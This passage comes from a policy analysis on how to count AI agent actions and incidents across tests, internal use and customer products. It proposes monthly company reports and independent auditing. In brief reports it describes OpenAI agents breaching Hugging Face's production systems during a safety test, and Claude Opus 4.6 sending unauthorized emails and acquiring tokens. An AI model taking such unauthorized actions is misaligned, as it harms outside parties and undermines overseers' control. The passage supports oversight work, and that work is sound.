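Training and safety testing also produce uncounted activity. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt practice tasks with real or simulated tools, and no customer pays for the tool calls in those attempts. Developers' own safety tests are also mostly missing from usage data. Tests that customers run through an API do appear there, and Anthropic could not separate them from real work in its sample.

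This affects how to count the incidents that came to light in 2026. The best-known is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by a group of OpenAI's agents. It happened during an OpenAI test of cyber capabilities, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of an Anthropic post. Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorized emails and aggressively acquired tokens during internal pilot use. Neither case is part of the customer activity counted above.

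| Incident | Where it arose | In the usage totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | A company's own safety test | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6's unauthorized emails and token acquisition | Internal pilot use | No |

A claim that billions of customer actions produced no incidents can consistently leave out these cases from tests and internal work, but it then covers only customer use. Including them means adding the actions from tests and internal work to *N*, and no company has published a total for its tests. Dividing these incidents by customer volume alone would give a rate that describes neither customer use nor tests and internal work.

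The Hugging Face case also shows that a test can have real effects. OpenAI was running a test, but the agents reached another company's production systems. Removing every test from a count would remove real effects along with simulated ones. It is safer to classify each action by the systems it reached and to record the purpose of the run separately.

Self-run models are even harder to count, because only the person running them has a log, and people who want to avoid monitoring have a good reason to run their own. Open-weight models are popular on OpenRouter, but neither that nor download counts show how many people run them privately.

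### Proposals for reporting agent activity

Most current proposals concern agents inside AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people and monitors oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. The billion screened decisions come from the second measure. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Anthropic described its methods so that other companies could use them.

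OpenAI goes further in one respect by arguing that AI companies should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It has also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behaviour by its models and published six in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Such reports would be more useful for counting if each gave the setting (a test, training, internal use or a customer's product) and the number of actions agents took in that setting over the same period.

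When publication is voluntary, companies decide what outsiders learn. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It calls for collecting existing indicators more systematically and developing new ones. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves.

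Outside evaluators could check the numbers. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk staff (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), and to have them report incidents and monitor its published measures.

But the public may not see all the evidence that evaluators see. The nonprofit METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data for a separate study of how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A similar right for auditors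 would help readers judge any audited count of agent actions.

Customers' agents get less attention in these plans. In its study of API traffic, Anthropic recommends that companies monitor agents after release and calls for joint research on linking API requests into sessions without exposing private data. It also warns against rules requiring people to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making agents safer. A reporting rule could avoid that problem by requiring companies to publish what happened without specifying how they must supervise agents.

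A short monthly report from each company would be enough to replace most of the assumptions in the estimate:

1. the number of tool calls, turns and sessions, with failed calls listed separately;
2. the share of calls in tests, internal work and customers' products, and the share the company could not classify;
3. for irreversible calls, the number that a person, a standing rule, a classifier or nobody approved, and the number made while somebody was following the work;
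4. the share of calls in which the agent could reach a working credential with more access than its task required;
5. the classifier's error rates, from samples that people checked by hand.

A company could do all of this without publishing customers' prompts or files. The fourth item would be the hardest for a model company, because its customers hold most of the credentials. A company could start with its own internal agents, since it controls both their logs and their permissions. Anthropic's monitor already screens every action its internal agents take.
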